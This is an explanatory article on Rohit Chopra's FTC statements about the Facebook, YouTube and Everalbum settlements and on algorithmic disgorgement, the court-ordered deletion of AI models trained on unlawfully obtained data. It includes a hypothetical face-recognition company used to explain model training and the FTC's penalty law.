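# Rohit Chopra's FTC statements on data misuse and the deletion of AI models

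## What was Chopra's role at the FTC, and what could the agency do about data misuse?

Rohit Chopra is an American consumer-protection official who served from May 2018 to October 2021 on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In statements on cases against Facebook, YouTube and the photo-app company Everalbum, he argued that a company should not keep what it gains from personal data it obtained unlawfully. In January 2021, the FTC extended that idea to AI in the Everalbum case by proposing an order that would make the company delete face recognition technology it had improved with users' photos. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion.

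Before joining the FTC, Chopra was the first student loan ombudsman at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of lenders and other financial firms. At the FTC he held a Democratic seat on the five-member commission. He left to run the bureau and did so until President Trump fired him in February 2025. FTC staff investigate and negotiate, but Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, his objection to that year's Facebook settlement, pointed out that only the commissioners as a body can compel documents, file lawsuits or refer a case to the Department of Justice.

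Under the rule restated in the FTC's *Quorums* (2005), an action ordinarily needs the agreement of a majority of the commissioners taking part, so three votes are enough when all five vote. Chopra voted against the Facebook and YouTube settlements, which both passed 3–2. A commissioner who loses may publish a dissent, and one who votes with the majority may publish a separate statement, as Chopra did in Everalbum. Neither document binds the company, a court or future commissioners. Commissioners can use them only to persuade, but when the commission splits 3–2, the minority view may prevail if one member of the majority changes their mind or is replaced.

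When Chopra was a commissioner, a president could not remove an FTC commissioner over a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court ended that protection 6–3 in June 2026, in a case about the firing of Rebecca Slaughter, who had served alongside Chopra (ABC13 Houston, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*, 2026).

### Why a model outlasts its data

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, runs a free photo storage app and promises customers that it will use their pictures only for backup. Its engineers then use ten million of those pictures to build a face recognition model, which Larkfield sells to an airport operator for $3 million a year.

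A model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Larkfield's is mostly a list of numbers called weights, say 100 million of them. To process a photo, the program does a lot of simple arithmetic on the pixels and weights to produce a short string of numbers, a sort of signature for the face. The weights start out random, so the signatures are useless at first.

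Training fixes this by trial and correction. The engineers feed in two photos of one customer and one of somebody else. The customer's two signatures should be close together, and the other person's should be far from both. When they aren't, the training software measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After millions of rounds, the signatures sort faces well, including faces that weren't in the training photos. The airport is paying for this ability to handle new faces. Its camera photographs a traveller, the model computes a signature, and the software compares it with the signature of the passport picture, without involving any Larkfield customer.

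Suppose a regulator makes Larkfield delete the photos. At two megabytes each, they fill about 20 terabytes. The model's weights, at four bytes each, fill 400 megabytes, one fifty-thousandth of the space, and are stored in a separate file. Deleting the photos doesn't change that file, so the airport's system works as it did before. Larkfield can no longer use those photos to train a better version, but it keeps the product. Its engineers also can't simply subtract the misused photos from the finished model, because every photo changed the same shared set of weights. The straightforward remedy is to delete the model and train a new one on photos the company had a right to use.

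In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, his comment on the Everalbum order, Chopra (2021) complained that earlier commission votes had let violators keep algorithms that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data".

### From complaint to order

The FTC's main instrument is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to them or to competition. Neither definition mentions data, but the FTC brings many of its privacy and cybersecurity cases under this section, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains. Larkfield would be an easy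 case of deception because it broke its promise about the photos.

The FTC (2025) describes the procedure in an overview of its powers. Staff investigate, usually in private. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may fight it before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners, and then in a federal appeals court. It may instead settle by signing a consent order, accepting binding duties without admitting liability and giving up its right to have a court review them. The FTC publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final.

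Besides prohibiting the conduct, an order of this kind can require corrective steps or impose extra duties designed to keep the company from offending again. The FTC cannot award money in its own administrative forum unless the company agrees to pay as part of a settlement.

A company that violates a final FTC order can face civil penalties, which are fines meant to punish. In 2019, the maximum was $42,530 per violation. If a court treated each of 1,000 deceived customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $42.5 million. The FTC must first offer such a case to the Department of Justice, which has 45 days to take it up. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came through this process because the company was already under a 2012 order.

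Children's data is the other main exception. Congress made a violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) count as a violation of an FTC rule, which can bring a civil penalty on the first offense. The toy maker VTech paid $650,000 under COPPA in the FTC's first children's privacy case about internet-connected toys, according to Manatt's *FTC Asks Lawmakers for Additional Authority*. The 2019 YouTube case also relied on COPPA.

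The FTC can also change an order it has already issued. Under Commission Rule 3.72(b), whose text appears in LegalFix's *Section 3.72*, the commissioners may act when they think changed facts, changed law or the public interest may require it. They serve the company with an "order to show cause", which lists the proposed changes and the reasons for them, and the company has thirty days to answer. The company can ask for a hearing and appeal the result, but the FTC does not need a court's permission to begin. Chopra thought this route valuable in the Facebook case because a new order could limit what the company collected, shared and used, while even a large fine would not change those practices.

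### Why a first deception usually cost nothing

If Larkfield has never had trouble with the FTC and all its customers are adults, it has no earlier order to violate and COPPA does not apply. Joseph Simons, the Republican chairman during most of Chopra's term, told lawmakers that Section 5 "does not provide for civil penalties" and that this weakened deterrence, so he and Chopra agreed that the gap existed. A member speaking at a May 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) made the same complaint and added that the agency had only 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security.

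Chopra partly blamed the commissioners for the lack of penalties. Section 18 of the FTC Act lets them write rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive, and a company that knowingly breaks such a rule can face penalties for a first offence. The procedure is slow because the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer informal hearings with some cross-examination. But by 2021 the commissioners had approved scores of settlements over deceptive data practices, and Chopra argued that nobody seriously disputed that the practices were illegal. He wrote that the commissioners could not seek penalties for even the worst offences on first discovery because they had never turned those precedents into a rule.

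Chopra also wanted to revive the FTC's neglected penalty offense authority. In *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*, a 2021 law review article, he and Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described how the agency can condemn a practice in a fully litigated order, send that decision to other companies, and seek penalties from any that knowingly continue the practice. They noted that a consent order does not count. The FTC's settlements in data cases therefore gave it no new decisions to send out.

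That left Section 13(b), which lets the FTC go straight to a federal court for an injunction. For decades, courts read it as also allowing them to order restitution, which returns consumers' losses, and disgorgement, which takes away a company's ill-gotten gains. To show how the two amounts can differ, Chopra and Levine imagine a company that wrongly charges $90 million in late fees because of corner-cutting that also saved it $10 million. Restitution would be $90 million, and disgorgement would be $100 million. Courts could not use either remedy to punish the company. If it had put its illegal profits into a successful marketing campaign, courts generally could not have taken the further gains from the campaign.

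Larkfield's customers paid nothing for the app, so there is no price to refund. The airport contract brings in $3 million a year, but Larkfield would hire an expert to testify that most of the model's value came from its engineers, or from photos it had obtained lawfully, and the FTC would have to hire its own expert to respond. The model looks much like the marketing campaign, in that it is an asset that keeps earning money after the original wrong.

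The FTC often settled such disputes for no money. Chopra and Levine counted 66 FTC consumer protection actions in 2018: 40 in federal court, 18 administrative and 8 seeking civil penalties. None of the 18 administrative cases produced a payment. The vast majority of privacy and data security cases against first-time offenders also ended without one, including the settlements with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012.

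Simons and the two other Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, defended this restraint in a 2019 matter about fake reviews of Sunday Riley skincare products. They argued that proving ill-gotten gains to a court's satisfaction could cost far more than it was worth to consumers. That is a real constraint for a small agency choosing among cases, but the argument is weaker once companies expect such restraint, because practices whose profits are hard to measure then become safe to try. Chopra and Levine accepted that a no-money order may be fair when the misconduct is of a new kind, but they did not think broken privacy promises were new.

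### What the Supreme Court took away

On April 22, 2021, three months after Chopra's Everalbum statement, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to obtain monetary relief. The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans on terms that the FTC called deceptive. A trial court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for all nine justices that Section 13(b) covers only "prospective injunctive relief, not retrospective monetary relief". The provision refers to injunctions and to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which is language about stopping conduct. Congress had also passed Section 19, which does allow monetary relief under certain conditions, and the Court thought it very unlikely that Congress would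 have done so if Section 13(b) already allowed the same relief without them.

Those conditions now apply to most first offences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC must first win a final order in an administrative proceeding. It must then sue in federal court within three years of the violation and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The decision did not affect penalties for breaking orders, rules or COPPA.

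Chopra and Levine called the ruling "a major loss" but said the agency had always relied too heavily on Section 13(b). Chopra's own Facebook dissent had put it first among the FTC's options, as a way to make the company forfeit revenue or profits from its illegal acts. In 2019 that was a respectable reading of the law, though one appeals court abandoned it that year. The ruling affects his argument about Facebook much less than it affects a case against a first-time offender like Larkfield, because a separate provision lets courts order disgorgement, as well as penalties, from a company that has broken an FTC order.

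Congress has not restored the power, though Senator Maria Cantwell has re-introduced a bill to bring monetary relief back. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), an account of the agency's recent testimony, reports that consumer recoveries have fallen significantly since the ruling. The Court's decision was only about money, so the FTC can still ask a judge for an injunction and write duties into a consent order. One such duty is deleting a model, which a company can accept in a settlement without anyone having to calculate the model's value.

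## Why did Chopra vote against the Facebook and YouTube settlements in 2019?

Chopra voted against both settlements because he thought each company would keep part of what it had gained from illegal data collection. He also thought each could keep running the business that had made breaking the law worthwhile. The FTC announced the Facebook settlement on July 24, 2019, and the YouTube settlement six weeks later.

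### The case against Facebook

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data. Facebook had told them, for example, that an outside app would get only the information it needed to run, when apps could reach nearly everything. The company settled, and a 2012 FTC order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. It also had to run a privacy programme that an outside assessor would check every two years.

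In March 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had used a personality quiz to harvest data from millions of Facebook users, possibly as many as 87 million (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Facebook had let the quiz's developer collect data about the app's users and their friends.

The FTC opened an investigation and alleged a much wider set of violations, which Chopra summarised in his dissent. When users chose to share information only with friends, the developers of apps those friends used could also access it. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access, but it let existing developers continue for at least another year and some favoured ones until 2018. Its internal documents described cutting off apps that collected too much data unless they spent more than a certain amount on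 Facebook advertising. Facebook also asked for phone numbers to protect people's accounts and then used the numbers for advertising. It falsely told users that face recognition would stay off unless they opted in.

Under the settlement, Facebook would pay $5 billion and accept a revised order. The order created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and put some limits on the company's use of phone numbers and face recognition. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive and controlling shareholder, would have to certify compliance every quarter. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. Rebecca Slaughter, the commission's other Democrat, also voted against the settlement.

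### Did the order deal with the cause?

Chopra traced the violations to behavioural advertising, which targets individuals using records of what they have done. Facebook took in $55.8 billion in 2018, mostly from advertisers, and the more it knew about a person, the better it could predict which ad that person would act on. Hiding the privacy settings helped this business. Chopra cited studies suggesting that as many as 75 percent of users wanted tighter settings. If they had found the right settings, Facebook would have had less data to offer app developers, whose products kept people on the platform and sent it more data.

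The advertising threshold is the best evidence for this account because it shows Facebook trading access to data for advertising money. Chopra's broader claim that the business model itself was the root cause rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Even so, he went as far as asking whether dominant platforms should face a moratorium on behavioural advertising.

The majority answered that this was a question for legislators. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said she shared many of the concerns about how companies collect and profit from data. But the law required the FTC to tie its remedy to the violations it had alleged, and she did not think a case about one company's order was the place to set national standards. She recalled that the agency's interventions in the 1970s had led critics to call it the "second most powerful legislature" in America.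 Her objection is strong against a general ban on behavioural advertising but weaker against limits on what Facebook alone could collect, since those would not have bound other companies.

Chopra objected that the order contained very few such limits. If a new Facebook product posed a material risk to privacy, the company had to write a statement describing what data it would collect and why, how it would tell users, and what it would do about the risks. Chopra applied this requirement to Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook would have to record the risks and describe its procedure for getting consent, "if any", but it could go ahead without asking for consent, however large the risks were. He compared this to regulators asking carmakers to list the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them.

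The comparison is a little unfair because the order also contained some fixed duties on face recognition, phone numbers, passwords and the deletion of information, as Chopra acknowledged in a footnote. He called these provisions meaningful but said they dealt with separate lapses and did not address Facebook's general collection of data. He also expected little from the new board committee, which could receive briefings but not veto decisions. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 percent of the votes, so he could in effect choose the directors who would pick the committee's members.

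Wilson called the same provisions "speed bumps". She said the FTC had no legal authority to remove Zuckerberg but could end his power to decide alone how Facebook handled data. The written reviews would go to him and the board, which would make it hard for either to claim ignorance later, and a false certification could bring civil or even criminal penalties. By December 2019, she was telling state attorneys general that the sign-offs had already focused the attention of managers and employees, according to *FTC Democrat Tells States* (Brody and Larson, 2019). However, she had voted for the settlement and was judging it less than five months later. The record of the 2012 order was less encouraging, since its outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had been reviewing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations were going on.

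### Was $5 billion enough?

Facebook's penalty was enormous by the usual comparisons. Polonetsky (2019), in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, noted that it was more than 15 times the FTC's previous privacy record and more than twice what a European regulator could have imposed. Chopra disputed the European comparison because Facebook's many violations over many years could have exposed it to several fines there. More importantly, he thought the FTC should measure a penalty against what the company had gained. A company that makes $100 million by breaking the law and then pays $100 million has lost nothing, so if it had a chance of never getting caught, it could expect to profit from breaking the law.

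His benchmark was a penalty that Google paid in 2012 for violating an FTC order of its own. The FTC had put Google's gains at $4 million or less, and Google paid $22.5 million:

- $22.5 million ÷ $4 million = 5.625, so the penalty was more than five times the gains.
- $5 billion of gains × 5.625 = about $28 billion, or half of Facebook's revenue in 2018.
- $5 billion penalty ÷ 5.625 = about $890 million, the most that Facebook could have gained if its penalty was to match Google's ratio.

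Chopra believed that a rigorous analysis would put Facebook's gains well above $5 billion, but he published no estimate of them, so the $28 billion only illustrates his test. He criticised the majority for citing no analysis of the gains, which is a serious omission in a settlement of this size, but his own figure also lacks one. His multiplier is weakly supported too, since it comes from one settlement involving a few million dollars. Courts also weigh several other factors when they set a penalty, including public harm and the company's good or bad faith. The principle that a penalty should exceed the gains is much easier to defend, and two members of the majority endorsed it in the YouTube case.

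Simons, the chairman, defended the amount on practical grounds. Next TV's *FTC's Simons* quotes him as predicting that years of litigation would probably achieve "far less". The maximum penalty depended on how a court would count violations. At up to $42,530 each, $5 billion corresponds to about 118,000 violations. Counting ten million deceived users separately would have put the maximum at $425 billion, while counting each misleading statement once could have made it tiny by comparison. Reuters' *Facebook may have overpaid in data privacy settlement* describes a Delaware court ruling according to which Facebook may have paid $4.9 billion more than the maximum it faced, which implies a maximum of about $100 million.

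Chopra accepted that going to court was risky, but said it was risky for Facebook too. He wanted the FTC to finish the investigation and open negotiations with the strongest demands it could justify, including limits on data collection.

### What did Facebook's executives get?

The settlement also contained a release, a clause in which the government gives up claims against a company or its executives. Facebook's release covered every Section 5 claim the FTC already knew about and every violation of the 2012 order, including violations the FTC had not discovered. If investigators had missed a 2016 violation of the order, for example, the FTC could no longer penalise Facebook for it, unless perhaps a court found that Facebook had actively hidden it. Chopra could not find another FTC order with such a broad release. He suggested modest alternatives, such as publishing a list of the known claims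 or making Facebook attest that it was aware of no further violations. Wilson's remarks on the day of the settlement did not address the release.

The release also protected Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and Facebook's other officers and directors. An FTC order binds a company's leaders as well as the company, and the leaders must take all reasonable steps to ensure compliance. Chopra objected that the majority could not point to any sworn testimony showing that Facebook's leaders had done so. The FTC had not interviewed Zuckerberg, although it regularly questioned and charged the executives of small companies, and it charged Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive. Under Justice Department guidelines, the department's lawyers were to preserve claims against individuals if they settled with a company before finishing the investigation.

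Chopra also wrote that there was already enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg. He complained that the investigation was incomplete, but he held a release to a higher standard than a charge. The FTC can charge someone on documents and public statements alone, and the accused person can then answer in court. A release ends the matter, so Chopra wanted strong evidence of innocence first. Wilson's main answer was the quarterly certification, which put Zuckerberg "on the hook" for the future but could not hold him responsible for anything he had done before 2019.

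### Data as a route to dominance

Finally, Chopra argued that Facebook had turned illegally obtained data into market power. He said the data helped the company attract developers and advertisers as people moved to smartphones. Facebook meanwhile made it hard for users to leave by omitting their network of friends from the file they could download, even though it let outside apps see that network. Brody and Larson reported that in December 2019 he urged state attorneys general to examine whether Facebook had broken its privacy promises to preserve its dominance. Facebook maintained that privacy and competition were separate issues, and Wilson had said that monopolisation claims fell outside the case.

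If Chopra was right, neither a fine nor deleting the data would undo the damage. A company that has used data to win users, developers and advertisers still has them after the data is deleted.

### What has happened to Facebook since?

Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the Facebook settlement in April 2020. In May 2023, after Chopra had left, the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, of breaching the order. According to the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), the agency served Meta with an order to show cause, the procedure Chopra had recommended in 2019. It proposed banning Meta from profiting from minors' data and tightening the limits on the company's use of face recognition.

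The FTC did not need a court's permission to begin, but Meta went to court, arguing that only the judge who had approved the settlement could change it. Kelly ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the order, but an appeals court disagreed in May 2025 and sent the dispute back to him, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer was still arguing the point at a hearing in November 2026. Three and a half years after the FTC proposed the new limits, they have not taken effect. The delay supports Simons's preference for terms that Facebook would accept at once, but it also shows what the FTC gave up by not negotiating firmer limits in 2019, when Facebook wanted a deal.

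Shareholders sued in Delaware over the $5 billion payment. According to a Meta securities filing, the parties agreed in principle to settle in July 2025, and the court scheduled a hearing for April 7, 2026 on whether to approve the terms. The suit is relevant to Chopra's warning that other companies might now try to buy broad immunity. If Facebook's maximum penalty was near $100 million, the company paid about fifty times that amount in a deal that also protected its executives.

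Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's separate monopoly case against Meta after a trial in 2025, ruling that Meta is not a monopoly, and in October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The FTC says that Meta monopolised "personal social networking services". Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The ruling makes Chopra's claims about dominance harder to defend, but it does not settle whether illegally obtained data helped Facebook to grow.

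A case in New Mexico has tested how large a penalty can be when a court counts violations broadly. In September 2026, a jury found that 26 statements by Facebook and its leaders on privacy, hate speech and other policies were misleading. The jury multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state and counted more than 43 million violations. State law allowed $5,000 for each, or more than $219 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to $25 billion. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that legal experts see the counting as the weakest point on appeal, because the state did not prove that particular people had seen the statements.

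Mathew also found that Zuckerberg knew Facebook was deceiving the public, according to Smalley. This finding strengthens Chopra's case for questioning Zuckerberg under oath before releasing him from liability. It does not establish that Zuckerberg violated the FTC's order, because it concerns state law and what Facebook told consumers.

### YouTube and the trained algorithm

The FTC announced its settlement with YouTube and its owner, Google, on September 4, 2019. The children's privacy law COPPA requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. That information includes persistent identifiers, which are codes that let a company recognise the same device over time. Google collected these codes from people watching channels it knew were for children and used them for behavioural advertising. It had promoted YouTube as a favourite website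 of children aged 2 to 12 while telling channel owners that the site had no users under 13.

Google agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York. It also agreed to build a system in which channel owners would say whether their content was for children.

This time, Chopra estimated the gains by extending figures for Google's revenue from behavioural advertising to the full period of the violations and allowing for growth. The FTC blacked out the numbers before publishing his dissent, but left the units visible, with the gains in millions and the penalty he would have aimed for in billions. His colleagues described the gains in his calculation as hundreds of millions of dollars. At the same ratio of penalty to gains as Google's 2012 penalty, gains of $200 million would have led to a penalty of about $1.1 billion, more than six times what Google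 paid.

Chopra thought his estimate might be too low because it left out several benefits, including the increased value of Google's "predictive algorithm trained by ill-gotten data". He noted that the settlement would not reverse this increase. YouTube's recommendation engine uses people's viewing histories to learn which videos are likely to keep someone watching. Like Larkfield's face recognition model, it would still work on new people after the illegal collection had stopped. A rival that obeyed COPPA would have less data to learn from and make worse recommendations. Its viewers might then leave for YouTube, which would widen the gap. A penalty based on past advertising revenue would not account for this advantage.

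Simons and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson*, agreed that a penalty should exceed a company's gains, and said the YouTube penalty did. They counted only the advertising on channels that Google actually knew were for children, because the FTC would have had to prove that knowledge for each channel. They added that Chopra had ignored the cost of the new system that Google, unlike its competitors, had to build. They thought a court was unlikely to award more, and did not want to "gamble the protection of children" on the chance that it would.

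They rejected the claim about the algorithm because COPPA expressly allows companies to analyse how people use children's content, and because any gain from better recommendation algorithms was "highly speculative". The legal reason is stronger. If Google could lawfully have learned some of the same things from permitted analysis, only part of the algorithm's extra value was ill-gotten, and Chopra did not try to separate that part. The difficulty of measuring a gain is a good reason not to put a number on it in court, but it does not show that the gain was small.

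Noah Phillips, the third member of the majority, wanted penalties to reflect harm as well. His *Separate Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2019) drew on an economic theory in which the penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of being caught. Under this theory, if a practice does $10 million of harm and regulators catch one offender in four, the penalty should be $40 million. He pointed out that children would have seen advertisements on YouTube anyway, so the harm lay only in how Google chose which ones to show. Chopra replied that harm to privacy is hard to calculate and that penalties exist to deter. The theory suits activities that society wants companies to continue when the benefits outweigh the harm. It fits COPPA less well, because Congress required a parent's consent for collecting children's data, whatever the collection might be worth to the company.

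The settlement required Google to stop "disclosing, using, or benefiting from" the information it had already collected, after a grace period of several months. Chopra evidently did not expect this clause to cover running an algorithm trained on that information, though doing so might seem to be a way of benefiting from it. Yet he did not propose that Google delete the algorithm. He had not asked for the deletion of any algorithm in the Facebook case either, although the complaint there included deception about face recognition. In 2019, he still treated the value of a trained algorithm as a reason for a larger penalty.

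## Why did Chopra call the Everalbum order a "course correction"?

Chopra called the order a "course correction" because it made Everalbum give up face recognition technology built with its users' photos, while Facebook and YouTube had kept technology they had improved with misused data. He was largely right about how the FTC had treated companies that were still in business. But the commissioners had already ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, and the Everalbum order matched the charges less closely than he suggested.

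### What Everalbum did with the photos

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, launched a photo storage app called Ever in 2015, and about 12 million people installed it. In February 2017 it added a feature called Friends, which used face recognition to group pictures by the people in them and let users tag each face with a name or nickname. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum switched face recognition on for everyone who used the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off.

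In May 2018, Everalbum began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition, and disabled it unless they clicked yes. Other users did not get this choice until April 2019. In July 2018, Everalbum posted a help article telling users that by turning on face recognition they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use the resulting data. Most users had never turned the feature on and could not turn it off, so the FTC charged the company with deception.

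The other charge concerned deactivated accounts. Everalbum told users that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos. About 36,000 users had done so since January 2017, but the company kept all their photos until at least October 2019.

Everalbum also had a business selling face recognition to other companies, under the brand Paravision. Sorenson, writing for a Harvard law journal, credits NBC News with revealing in 2019 that the company had used customers' photos to develop this product, which it marketed to police and military clients among others. Everalbum combined millions of faces from Ever with faces from public datasets. It selected people whom users had tagged in several pictures, so it knew which pictures showed the same person, as a face recognition model needs to during training. It built four datasets in this way:

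| When | Whose photos Everalbum left out | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | Nobody's on grounds of location | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| April 2018 | US and EU residents | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Everalbum sent it to a federal laboratory for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Anyone who had not turned face recognition on | Everalbum used it in the app and sold it through Paravision |

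Roughly 300,000 people answered the question about face recognition, and about 25 percent, or 75,000, turned it off. This supports Chopra's statement that Everalbum had "clear evidence" that many users did not want to take part. Three times as many people said yes, but Everalbum's pop-up message only asked whether they wanted Ever to create albums of them and their friends, and did not mention a commercial product.

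### What did Everalbum have to delete?

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines, counted from the date of the final order:

- **30 days** for the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- **90 days** for face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to their creation. A face embedding is a string of numbers computed from a picture of a face, like the signatures in the Larkfield example.
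- **90 days** for any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users, which included their photos.

The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to get users' express consent before using their biometric information to make embeddings or train face recognition.

Everalbum had the same deadline for deleting embeddings and models, but the tests for what it had to delete were different. If a user had clicked yes, Everalbum could keep her embeddings but not a model trained on her photos. The share of the training data that came from Ever did not matter, so Everalbum would have had to delete even a model trained on a million licensed faces and a thousand faces from Ever.

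All five commissioners voted for the proposed order in January 2021, and only Chopra published a separate statement. Simons had left by the final vote in May, and the remaining commissioners approved it 4–0 after receiving two public comments. Simons and Wilson, who had rejected Chopra's claim about YouTube's algorithm in 2019, did not explain why they accepted the deletion of Everalbum's models.

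### Were the models the fruits of deception?

Chopra praised the order for making Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", by which he meant technology enhanced by "improperly obtained photos". The FTC's account of the case does not quite support this. In both the complaint and the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the two charges concern what Everalbum told users about face recognition in the app and about deleting their photos. The FTC did not charge the company with training models on the photos.

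Everalbum built none of its four datasets while the help article was misleading, from July 2018 to April 2019. It built three before it posted the article and the last one four months after every user had a choice about face recognition. It also left photos from deactivated accounts out of all four, so the photos it had wrongly kept were not used for training. The order still covered the model that Paravision sold, even though that model came from the August 2019 dataset, which was limited to users who had turned face recognition on.

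A better argument for deleting the model is that someone who agrees to let an app sort her holiday pictures has not clearly agreed to help build a security product. The friends in those pictures may never have used Ever, and Everalbum treated its users as vouching for their friends' approval. The FTC could have argued that hiding the commercial use was deceptive, but it did not bring that charge.

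The FTC can also order more than the reversal of a particular violation. Rebecca Slaughter, who became acting chair in January 2021, set out the legal basis that August in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*. She relied on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". She cited a 1952 Supreme Court decision that allows the FTC to close off every route to the prohibited goal, not just the one the company took. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, call such measures "fencing-in" remedies. They add that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that it might not get from a court.

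The order is weak evidence that the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model only loosely connected to the deception, because Everalbum agreed to its terms in a settlement.

### Had the FTC done this before?

The FTC had already ordered the deletion of algorithms before the Everalbum case, with Chopra's support. In July 2019, on the same day it announced the Facebook settlement, the FTC announced settlements with two men behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. One was Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and the other was Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed the personality quiz. The commissioners voted 5–0 to make both men delete the data from the quiz and any work derived from it. Four months later, they unanimously imposed similar terms on Cambridge Analytica itself. The FTC's *Final Order* covered "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data.

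Kogan's algorithm is a clearer example of the fruits of deception than Everalbum's models. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Phillips explained that about 250,000 to 270,000 Americans answered survey questions and let the app collect their Facebook "likes". Kogan used their answers to train an algorithm that inferred personality from likes alone, so he could then score their friends, who had not answered any questions. The FTC estimated that he and the firm harvested data on 50 to 65 million friends. The app displayed a promise not to download identifiable information, but it took users' Facebook IDs. Half of the participants had initially refused access to their data, and the promise was meant to change their minds.

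Cambridge Analytica had little at stake by then, however. It had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint. Phillips listed the deletion of algorithms among the order's terms but gave no separate reason for it.

Everalbum was still selling its technology, and its order seems to have been the first to make an operating company delete the models behind a commercial product. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), in *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data*, thought it was the first FTC order to require the deletion of any work derived from ill-gotten data, but this overlooks the Cambridge Analytica order. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) noted that earlier orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data.

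Chopra contrasted Everalbum with the Facebook and YouTube settlements and did not mention Cambridge Analytica. The contrast is fair within limits, because Facebook had also deceived people about face recognition and was a far more powerful company. But one settlement could not commit the FTC to a new course. In March 2026, Mark Meador, a current commissioner, said that deletions like the one in Everalbum are "viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

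### Why was there no fine?

Everalbum paid no penalty. It had no earlier FTC order to violate, and the FTC did not accuse it of breaking the children's privacy law COPPA. Everalbum had tried to screen out the faces of children under 13 for only three of its four datasets, but COPPA covers information that companies collect from children, not pictures of them that adults upload. Everalbum could face a penalty only if it broke the new order, up to $43,280 per violation.

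Chopra called the missing penalty "unfortunate". He again urged the commissioners to write a rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, and he cited his work with Levine on the agency's penalty offense authority. Writing a rule would also have had the advantage of requiring the commissioners to decide whether training a model on customers' photos without telling them was itself illegal, a question that the Everalbum settlement left open.

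The FTC tried both ideas. In August 2022, it asked for public comment on possible Section 18 rules on commercial surveillance and data security, but it had not proposed a rule when its chair, Lina Khan, left in early 2025. The penalty offense authority was quicker to use because it relies on old decisions. In October 2021, the month Chopra left, the agency began sending hundreds of companies notices about practices such as fake reviews. In September 2023, it warned five tax preparation companies that they could face penalties for using customers' confidential information for unrelated purposes without consent. That is close to what Chopra wanted, but it covers only a narrow kind of data misuse, so a photo app that broke its promises for the first time would probably still avoid a federal fine.

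### Did state laws protect people better?

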